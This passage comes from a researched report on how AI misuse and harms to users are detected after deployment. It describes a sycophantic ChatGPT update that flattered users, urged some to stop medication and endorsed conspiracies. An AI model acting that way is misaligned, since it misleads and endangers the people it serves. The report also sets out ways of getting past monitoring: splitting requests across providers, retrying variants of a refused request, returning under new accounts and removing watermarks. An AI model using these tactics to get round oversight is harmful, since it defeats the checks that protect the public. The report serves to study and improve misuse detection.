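| Redesigned toxins | Helped with the research and with progress reports | The stated aims were mostly medical, but the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague |

A more accurate classifier would not have settled these cases, because the requests were what they appeared to be. Even questioning the scientists might not have helped. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which developed biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

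Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it is not available, so it did not have to decide what the research was for. This was quick and easy to justify, but it is a poor general solution because it penalises honest scientists in those countries and does nothing about dangerous ones in countries where Claude is available.

Anthropic wants to limit use of its models for the most sensitive biology to users whose identity and institution it has checked. The checks could cover who funds a project, whether the laboratory has a licence and whether a safety committee has approved the work. A state programme with all the required documents would still pass. Scientists at small or poor institutions may also struggle to qualify, so the company should publish its criteria and let people appeal.

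Blocking the riskiest requests helped even when nobody knew the user's intent. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models limited the work to some of the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained little beyond clerical help and some help with study design. Outside biologists have not had a chance to check this estimate.

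### Bans and the people who come back

AI companies usually respond to misuse by closing the account. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the Chinese espionage campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. Mapping the whole operation first and then banning every account at once might have caught more of them, but it would have given the attackers up to ten more days.

Some misusers return soon after they are banned. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of the May ban, and within weeks was developing the platform again through new accounts under different identities. Anthropic accuses people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. When it banned these accounts, the people using them quickly switched to a second set.

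The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of success. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so 29 bans stopped at most one person. Companies would do better to publish how many separate operations they stopped and how many had returned three months later. Anthropic tries to recognise returning misusers by their behaviour, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

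A ban may also come after the misuser no longer needs the model. A consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system runs on its owner's computers with other AI models, so the surveillance could continue. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons had likewise built simulation software that did not depend on Claude.

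Refusing a request doesn't always stop the misuse. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

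OpenAI does not disclose when it banned this user, but the account was evidently still open two weeks after the refusal. The user's later requests revealed an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which OpenAI would not have learned about from those requests if it had banned the user immediately. A company can reasonably leave an account open for a short time if it blocks the harmful requests and learns something that helps protect the targets. Leaving an account open is much harder to defend when the user is a fraudster who is taking money from people every day.

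Publicly exposing a misuse campaign can alert people who are working for it unknowingly, which a ban alone can't do. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America, which had set up a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees did much of the centre's research themselves, apparently without knowing who they were working for. They could have continued without ChatGPT, but OpenAI's announcement gave them a chance to find out and leave.

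### Warning victims and telling the police

Companies seem to find it easier to warn organisations than individuals. Anthropic notified organisations affected by the Chinese espionage and worked with victims of the ShinyHunters attackers to repair the damage. It passed details of the fake dating apps to Apple, Google and other AI companies, but does not report that anyone told the 25,000 or more people who had talked to characters on the apps.

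An AI company may know only a victim's first name and the messages a scammer pasted into a chatbot. The app store, bank or messaging service can often contact the victim directly, and a warning from a service they already use may be easier to believe. When AI companies pass on a lead, they could ask the recipient to warn victims and report how many it reached. Warnings need to be fast because someone who has lost $1,000 to a romance scam may be about to send more.

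Both companies say they share information with "authorities", but they rarely name the agency or give the date, and the public seldom learns what the agency did. Outsiders therefore usually cannot judge whether a referral prevented any harm. Without endangering an investigation, the companies could publish yearly figures for each country showing how many cases they referred, how long after recognizing the misuse they did so, and how many referrals received a reply.

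Referring a case to the local authorities is also difficult when they are involved in the misuse. In the Takaichi case the misuser was linked to the police, and in Mali the customer was the state's intelligence service. In such cases a company can alert the targets, or the governments of the countries where they live, but an arrest is unlikely.

Some users in the Cambodian network discussed workers' debts, fines, apparent detention and attempts to escape, which led OpenAI to warn that people running the scams may themselves be victims of trafficking. Police who treated everyone in the building as a fraudster could make things worse for any victims. In such a case, the authorities informed should include an agency that deals with trafficking. OpenAI gave information to "relevant authorities" without saying whether they included one.

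### The missing detection rate

These cases do not show what share of misusers the companies catch, because the reports cover only the misusers who were caught. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic does not publish broader figures on the scale of misuse it detects. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they are not typical of the misuse it caught.

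Suppose one company has 20 serious misusers and catches 16, while another has 1,000 and catches 50. The second company can publish about three times as many cases, although it catches only 5% of its misusers and the first catches 80%. A reader who sees only the reports therefore can't tell which company has better investigators or which has the more dangerous model.

Published delays have the same weakness, because they cover only the operations that were caught. If 40 out of 100 operations end in a ban after two weeks and the other 60 go unnoticed for more than a year, the median delay is two weeks among the published cases but over a year for all 100. The published cases may also include too many long operations, which would bias the delay upward, because an attacker who abandons an account after three hours gives investigators little time to notice. Nobody outside the companies can tell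 which bias is larger.

A company could measure its detection rate by planting test accounts. Testers would imitate fraudsters or spies without telling the investigators, and someone independent would record which accounts the investigators found. If they found 40 out of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 67% to 89%. Because the testers would know when they began misusing each account, the test would also give the detection delays missing from the table.

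This would be a better test than examining the sessions of people in a bug bounty, whom the company already knows about. The testers would have to make sure that the fake criminals had only fake victims, since Anthropic's cybersecurity tests reached real companies by mistake in 2026. The main weakness is that testers can imitate only the kinds of misuse they have thought of. A high score would be weak evidence that the company could catch a new kind of misuse, or a state agency with more patience than any tester.

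Police records would provide a sample of real misusers. If police found that 200 convicted fraudsters had used a particular chatbot, and its maker had banned 30 of them before their arrest, the detection rate for this group would be 15%. The rate would probably be lower for fraudsters in general, because those careless enough for the police to catch are also easier for the company to catch. The police would need a legal basis for sharing the account details, and the company should return only the totals to researchers.

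Victims' records could reveal misusers whom the police never identify. OpenAI's investigators have matched text from ChatGPT with posts on social media. In one case, ChatGPT wrote seven comments in response to a single request, and the investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. A company could similarly search its chat logs for scam messages that victims have saved, then check whether it had already banned the accounts used to generate them. This search would miss messages that scammers had rewritten, and short phrases such as "I miss you" would match millions of innocent users.

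In August 2025 the FBI warned the public about fake law firms that promised to recover money for victims of fraud. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts involved in this scam, but did not say when. Without that date, we can't tell whether OpenAI banned the accounts before the FBI's warning or months afterwards, in which case the warning could have helped it act sooner.

Companies can also search their own records again to estimate how much misuse their monitoring misses. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not disclose how many of the worrying projects its normal monitoring had already flagged. If monitoring had flagged three out of ten, for example, it would have caught at most 30% of the worrying projects, because the search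 may have missed some too.

Researchers could also use the overlap between two companies' cases to estimate how many cases both missed, as with incident databases. But OpenAI and Anthropic pass each other tips, so the researchers would have to count only the cases each company found before hearing about them from the other.

Companies have little reason to publish a low detection rate, and even publishing successes can hurt them. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat disruption team and now works at Google, predicted that some of the press would blame Claude for the cases in Anthropic's September report without mentioning that Anthropic had uncovered them. He warned, "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop" (quoted by Martin). A regulator could run the same test with planted accounts on every large developer and publish all the results together.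 Companies with poor scores would then have a reason to improve, and none would look worse merely for being the only one to publish.

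## How do harms to ordinary users come to light?

Unlike spies and fraudsters, most people harmed by a chatbot have no reason to hide how they use it, but they may not recognise the harm, and some enjoy the conversations that cause it. Harms took very different lengths of time to come to light in three cases from 2025 and 2026: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, delusions and self-harm linked to chatbots, and sexualised images of real people made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

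### An update that flattered everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, using a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery.

The automated tests before release looked good. When OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, they preferred it and were more likely to return daily, according to a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times republished. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking, behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

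The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes more serious cases, in which ChatGPT encouraged users to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories.

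By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem, then made its first change within hours. On Tuesday, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that OpenAI's chief executive had promised a fix. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so each extra day would have exposed many people.

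OpenAI could have avoided the delay by acting on its staff's doubts. It has since promised to block launches over such doubts even when user tests look good.

The withdrawal also made a milder form of the same fault the default again. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic.

### Delusion, dependence and self-harm

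OpenAI had seen signs of emotional dependence before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 it supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and some users became distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later told the New York Times that some harm to users "was foreseen".

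The timeline below combines dates from that investigation, *The Watchtower Imperative*, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The last of these reconstructs what OpenAI and the public knew at each point.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old dies by suicide after becoming dependent on an AI companion |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, and posts about emotional use of ChatGPT begin to rise |
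| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o discusses emotional reliance |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders receive a wave of strange emails from users who believe ChatGPT is revealing mysteries of the universe |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, dies by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT |
| May 2025 | Rolling Stone publishes the earliest known press report of delusions linked to ChatGPT |
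| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue, and OpenAI releases GPT-5, which pushes back more against delusions |
| October 2025 | OpenAI improves GPT-5's responses to distress and estimates how many users are affected |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar". If the harm began with GPT-4o's release, OpenAI took about ten months to detect it and another five to make the first major change to the model. Both figures are rough because nobody knows when the first user became delusional. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had been closely tracking personal and mental health uses for "the past year or so". If that is right, the company recognised the risk sooner and took longer to respond.

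OpenAI started to investigate in autumn 2024. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so this result does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes.

Outsiders could have noticed the change in use at about the same time. In the Reddit study, Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a public forum. As with Clio, software identified recurring themes without a preset list. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3% in November 2025, and the rise began around GPT-4o's release.

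The researchers then worked out when someone monitoring the forum could have detected the growth. Their method raises an alert once there is strong evidence that a theme has grown by more than 5% over its earlier average, and it limits the chance of a false alert to 10% however long the monitoring lasts. The earliest alert for therapy would have come on 29 October 2024, about five months before the emails.

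But they chose that theme with hindsight, and tests based on their first set of themes, from March 2023, never raised an alert. A rise in posts about therapy is also weak evidence of harm, since about 20% of those posts described ChatGPT's positive impact. Reddit's users are not typical of the public, either. Still, an alert would have given OpenAI a good reason to search its usage records for signs of distress, which it was not yet doing.

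### What OpenAI's estimates measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Out of 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. If 0.05% of the same people would have shown signs of psychosis or mania without ChatGPT, it would account for the other 0.02%, or 160,000 people. If 0.07% would have shown them anyway, it would account for none. OpenAI also warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the results.

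The October safeguards included more referrals to crisis lines, reminders to take breaks, and software that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the new version of GPT-5 gave the desired response 92% of the time, up from only 27% for the August version.

Clinicians compared the new version with a different model, GPT-4o, and found a smaller improvement. They judged that it gave 39% fewer undesirable answers in mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

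OpenAI now tests new models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. It built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company took months to recognise these harms, but it can now check for them before each launch.

### Grok's images of real people

By late December 2025, people were using Grok to create sexual abuse images of children and images of real people in little clothing without their consent, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these images showed people who presented as women, Computer Weekly reported. Some of those images may have been consensual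 or fictional, but the study established within days that people commonly used Grok to make images of this kind.

Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, as UK law requires.

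X first reportedly stopped non-paying users from editing photos of real people in this way, but paying users still could. On 14 January it announced a wider restriction, under which Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear the next morning. The change reportedly covered Grok's public replies on X but not a separate Grok assistant there.

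The legal response took longer. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) set out the next steps in its investigation and the limits of the UK's Online Safety Act for chatbots. The EU amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, started applying on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the outcry (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company can change one product much faster than lawmakers can pass a ban, but the ban also applies to app makers that ignore public criticism.

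### Why some harms surface sooner

| Case | Harm began | Someone able to act recognised it | First major measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 |
| Delusion and dependence | Unknown, possibly May 2024 | March 2025 at the latest | August 2025 |
| Grok's images | By 25 December 2025 | 5 January 2026 at the latest | 14 January 2026 |

In these cases, people notice within days when a sudden change affects everyone, but a harm that develops slowly and affects few people can take a year or more to come to light, especially if it resembles problems that are common without AI.

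Part of the explanation is the number of complaints. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in 100,000 of those affected by a fault complains publicly. A fault that affects everyone produces 5,000 complaints, perhaps in a single weekend. A harm that affects 0.07% of users reaches 350,000 people but produces only three or four complaints, which may be months apart. Each case also has a plausible explanation other than the chatbot, as heart attacks did in people taking rofecoxib.

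Three cases are too few to prove the pattern, but the March and April versions of GPT-4o allow a closer comparison because they had the same users and a similar fault. The April version was noticeably worse than the March one, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI then went back to the March version, which had been in use for about four weeks before the April version was withdrawn. A gradual change can evidently go uncorrected even when it affects every user.

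Grok's images complicate the pattern, because they harmed a minority of people and still drew a rapid response. The images were public, so victims, journalists and researchers could see them, whereas conversations about delusions or suicide were private. A harm's visibility may therefore matter as much as the number of people it affects. A harm can also happen quickly but take longer to come to light. Adam Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died the next month, but his parents didn't sue until August.

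### Families, journalists and courts

Families can often see harm that the user and the company miss. A user with a delusion may believe the chatbot has told them the truth, while a parent or partner notices that the user has stopped sleeping or seeing friends. After a death, relatives may find the conversations on the person's phone or computer.

Journalists can connect such cases. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. It also interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, who described doubts about the April update. The cases showed that people in very different circumstances had similar experiences, which a single family could not have known, although newspapers look for the most striking cases.

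A lawsuit can force a company to answer. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a specific fault engineers could test and fix. Courts can also order a company to hand over internal documents. But lawsuits are slow, and they usually depend on a severe injury and a family willing to make it public. The first filings contain only one side's account, and a settlement may keep the evidence secret.

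The 14-year-old who died in February 2024 had used Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. His mother sued in October 2024. A year later the company announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025, 21 months after his death. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, after facing several lawsuits over the deaths of minors.

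In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, which can delay the release of evidence. The buyer of Character.AI's platform will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This protects their privacy, but someone should preserve the records relevant to the lawsuits, since those records may be the best evidence of what the characters told these users.

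### Pooling individual reports

Most people who have a bad experience with an AI system will never reach a journalist or a court. In 2025 researchers at the University of California proposed aggregated individual reporting, which would collect many people's reports about one system and search them for patterns. Anyone the system affects could report, including a user's family. The organiser could be the system's maker, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator. The organiser would decide in advance which patterns should lead to action.

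Dai, Raji and colleagues think that X served as an accidental version of this in April 2025. Likes and reposts quickly showed that many people had the same complaint about ChatGPT's flattery. Reddit posts about delusions read more like separate personal stories, which made them easier to dismiss.

Organizations that collect complaints also need to look for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes consumers' complaints to their banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from such patterns. By contrast, staff at VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, continually look for patterns and have discovered several side effects that way.

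Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical method for finding groups that suffer more harm than others. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of users:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative tendency to report

Suppose under-25s are 20% of a chatbot's users but send 35% of the reports, which is 1.75 times their share of users. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a given harm, their risk of that harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

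Chance patterns are another problem, because an organiser who checks after every report will eventually see one. One version of the method avoids this by treating the reports as a series of bets. Imagine starting with $1 and betting that each new report will come from a particular group, which makes up 10% of users. The test asks whether it sends more than 20% of the reports. With a suitable stake, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the money stays level on average:

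0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

In that case, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%, however long the betting lasts. An organiser testing 29 groups would bet separately on each and wait for one bet to reach $290, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%. If the group really sent half of all reports, the bet on it would typically reach $290 after about 50 reports.

The researchers tried this on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Other versions and settings needed between 34 and 111 reports. These numbers are small, but the researchers already knew which illness to examine.

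### False reports and loyal users

Even honest reports can mislead. The same researchers simulated reports from mortgage applicants refused by three large US lenders, and tested for groups whose financially healthy members were refused unusually often. In one simulation, the applicants in the worst financial health were the most likely to report. In that simulation, one version of the test flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal, although it was designed to find groups whose share of reports was at least 60% higher than their share of applicants.

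Coordinated false reports could do more damage. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and sends 200 of 1,000 honest reports, so the ratio of its share of reports to its share of users is 1. If someone adds 250 false reports in the group's name, the group accounts for 450 of 1,250 reports, or 36%, and the ratio rises to 1.8. A company could check whether the reported conversations took place, but anyone collecting reports outside the company would need its help or copies of the conversations from users. Even if a conversation took place, the user may have staged it.

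The harder problem for chatbots is that users may defend a harmful product. In the week after GPT-5's release, 27% of posts on r/ChatGPT complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and at least 30% of these complaints involved emotional attachment or therapy. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. When it later planned to shut the model down on 13 February 2026, some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A system that only counted complaints would have flagged the safer model as the problem. Reporting forms should therefore include questions about what happened to the person, such as lost sleep, a hospital stay or a break with family, and organisers should count relatives' reports separately from users'.

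Someone also has to pay for the system and act on its results. A company has the user figures the method needs, but it can ignore unwelcome findings or keep them secret. Independent projects often struggle to survive. For example, UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai, Raji and colleagues cite as a well-regarded outside audit, no longer exists. A regulator with stable funding could require large chatbot makers to supply the number of users in each age group.

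## Which uses stay out of sight or cannot be recalled?

Even a regulator with full access to the big chatbot makers' records would miss some uses, because those companies never receive some requests, delete others immediately, and see only part of some projects.

| Use | What the model's maker can see | Who else could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the user's own computers | Nothing | Nobody, until the results reach someone else |
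| Open-weight model on rented computers | Nothing | The host, if it looks |
| Hosted model with zero data retention | Each request, through software, as it arrives | The customer |
| Agent that a user built | The requests, if the model is hosted | The websites, banks and other services the agent deals with |
| Work divided among several companies' models | One part each | The target, or the companies if they compare records |

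### Models that run without their maker

The largest gap in monitoring is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how they are used. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 such models between November 2023 and March 2026. The number of users is unknown, because one person may download a model many times and one download may serve a company with millions of customers.

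People also modify these models and share the results. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026 (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, so there is often no company for an investigator to contact.

Large businesses use open-weight models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and found much of it "hard to track". Airbnb told them that customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid the models' developers, so sales figures,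 which help drug regulators estimate exposure, would not have included this use.

These cases show that such use can be large without the model's maker being able to see it. They don't show how common it is, because the committees looked closely at only three companies and the committees' chairmen want American businesses to rely less on Chinese AI. Airbnb and DoorDash answered when Congress asked, but a fraudster would not. Even a company hosting a model can't see some uses. For example, one Chinese military project called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet.

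A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers could check their requests with a classifier, much as OpenAI does. A company that only rents out computers can usually see who is paying and how much computing they use, but not what they ask the model.

### Customers whose prompts nobody keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it exempts customers it approves for zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that software still checks each of these customers' requests, but OpenAI doesn't keep the text and its staff can't review it.

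Checking each request separately misses patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of working, 500 attempts give the attacker a 92% chance of at least one success. A company that keeps no text may be able to count the failures, but can't see that they were all versions of the same request.

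For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models in June 2026, including for customers whose data it previously hadn't kept. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors didn't adopt it too, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI didn't adopt it, and in August previewed a system for spotting abuse across requests without showing staff the prompts.

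Anthropic then changed its approach. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the newest public models with zero retention, which reopened the gap for them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system reached public testing in late November. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring.

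The two systems differ in who receives the alert. Anthropic's system alerts the customer, whose staff investigate. This works well for a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to stop both, but it is a weak safeguard when the customer is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI also learns the type and severity of the suspected misuse and can act against the account, but it can't read the evidence unless the customer shares it.

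OpenAI can end a customer's zero-retention arrangement to investigate a severe risk, but it gives written notice first, so a guilty customer would know to stop or go elsewhere. The main exception to zero retention is for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review whatever the customer's settings.

Even a 30-day retention period can be too short. Anthropic did not discover the April break-in until July, and would have lost the evidence if it had deleted its test records after 30 days.

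### Agents that users put together

An agent needs tools to do more than write. Tools are small programs that let a model read files, browse the web or send money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most downloads were for software development, but tools for financial transactions were also growing fast.

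This kind of monitoring can give early warning. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar tool in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Stein suggests watching for wide adoption of password-guessing tools as a sign of what criminals have become able to do. The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial that tracked payment tools.

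But only 24% of the tools had download figures, and a download doesn't show whether an agent used the tool or what for. Private copies don't appear at all. AI helped write 62% of new tool packages in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If agents start writing their own tools as they need them, public lists will miss more of what agents can do.

The services an agent deals with may have the best view of its actions. A bank sees every transfer, for example, but may not know that an agent made it, or that the same agent is emptying accounts at ten other banks.

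### Work divided among several companies

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people behind malicious campaigns may use different models at different stages. Even a company that keeps every record can miss such a campaign. Suppose each company's software raises an alarm after ten related suspicious requests. Someone who needs 24 could send eight to each of three companies without triggering an alarm.

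A misuser could also split a task, giving a strong hosted model the difficult parts that look harmless and an open-weight model the few parts the hosted one would refuse. No company would then receive a suspicious request.

AI companies already pass each other tips, but only after one of them becomes suspicious. They could also compare coded versions of suspicious users' email addresses and payment details. This would catch people who reuse an identity, but it could also spread one company's false alarm to all the others. A match should therefore lead to a review rather than an automatic ban.

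### Why discovery is worth less without a recall

A company can replace a hosted model for everyone within about a day, as OpenAI did after the flattering update. Withdrawing a drug takes longer because patients still have tablets at home, but pharmacies stop selling it and those tablets run out.

A downloaded model never runs out, and its owner can copy it. Withdrawing one is like withdrawing a drug that anyone can make at home from a public recipe. A misuser also wants to keep a dangerous model, whereas most patients want to stop taking a dangerous drug.

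The value of finding a harm sooner depends on how much of it the response can stop:

harm prevented = harmful uses per day × days saved × share of harmful use that the response stops

Suppose a flaw leads to ten harmful uses a day. If it is in a hosted model that the company can fix completely, finding it 50 days sooner prevents 500 harmful uses. If it is in an open-weight model, and a corrected version replaces the old one in only 10% of harmful uses, finding it 50 days sooner prevents only 50. If both models are corrected on day 110 and the old open-weight version stays in use until day 1,000, the open-weight model will have 9,110 harmful uses in total, compared with 1,100 for the hosted model.

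The share is much higher for accidental harms, because honest businesses will usually replace a faulty model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its others almost immediately. But a business must first know that it has the model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would help businesses trace faulty models, much as batch numbers help them trace faulty drugs.

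For deliberate misuse, the share may be close to zero. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It was about as capable at this as an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. If investigators discovered a new criminal use of the model, they could warn people but couldn't recall it.

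### What can still catch or limit these uses

Victims can report a harm without knowing which model caused it, and outsiders can sometimes identify the model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But victims' reports come after the damage, and people who never realise they were deceived won't report it.

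Social networks, banks and phone companies can act sooner. They see fake accounts, unusual payments and thousands of similar calls, and can block them whether a person, a hosted model or a downloaded one is responsible. They are the best replacement for an AI company's monitoring when the harm has to pass through their services. They can't help when someone uses a model privately to plan a crime, or becomes dependent on an AI companion that runs on their own laptop.

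Hugging Face and similar sites can count downloads, trace which models were built from which, and remove models made for abuse. Removing a model stops new downloads from that site but doesn't delete existing copies, which people can rename and post elsewhere.

AI companies can also mark what their models produce. One method for text uses a secret key to split the possible words into two equal lists, with a new split at each step, and makes the model slightly favour one list. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured lists, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations higher, which is strong evidence of the mark. If companies let social networks check for their marks, investigators could connect the pieces of a campaign that used several hosted models.

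Text watermarks are much weaker for open-weight models, because users control the software that picks the words and can switch the watermark off. Rewriting the text can also remove it. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

Wider defences don't depend on identifying the model. Software makers can fix the flaws that attackers exploit, and banks can delay unusual transfers. These measures also restore some of the value of early discovery. If a security update blocked 60% of the harmful uses in the earlier example, finding the flaw 50 days sooner would prevent 300 of them instead of 50. But banks, hospitals and software makers have to pay for these defences instead of the company that released the model, and small organisations are often slow to install updates.

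### Reporting beyond the largest developers

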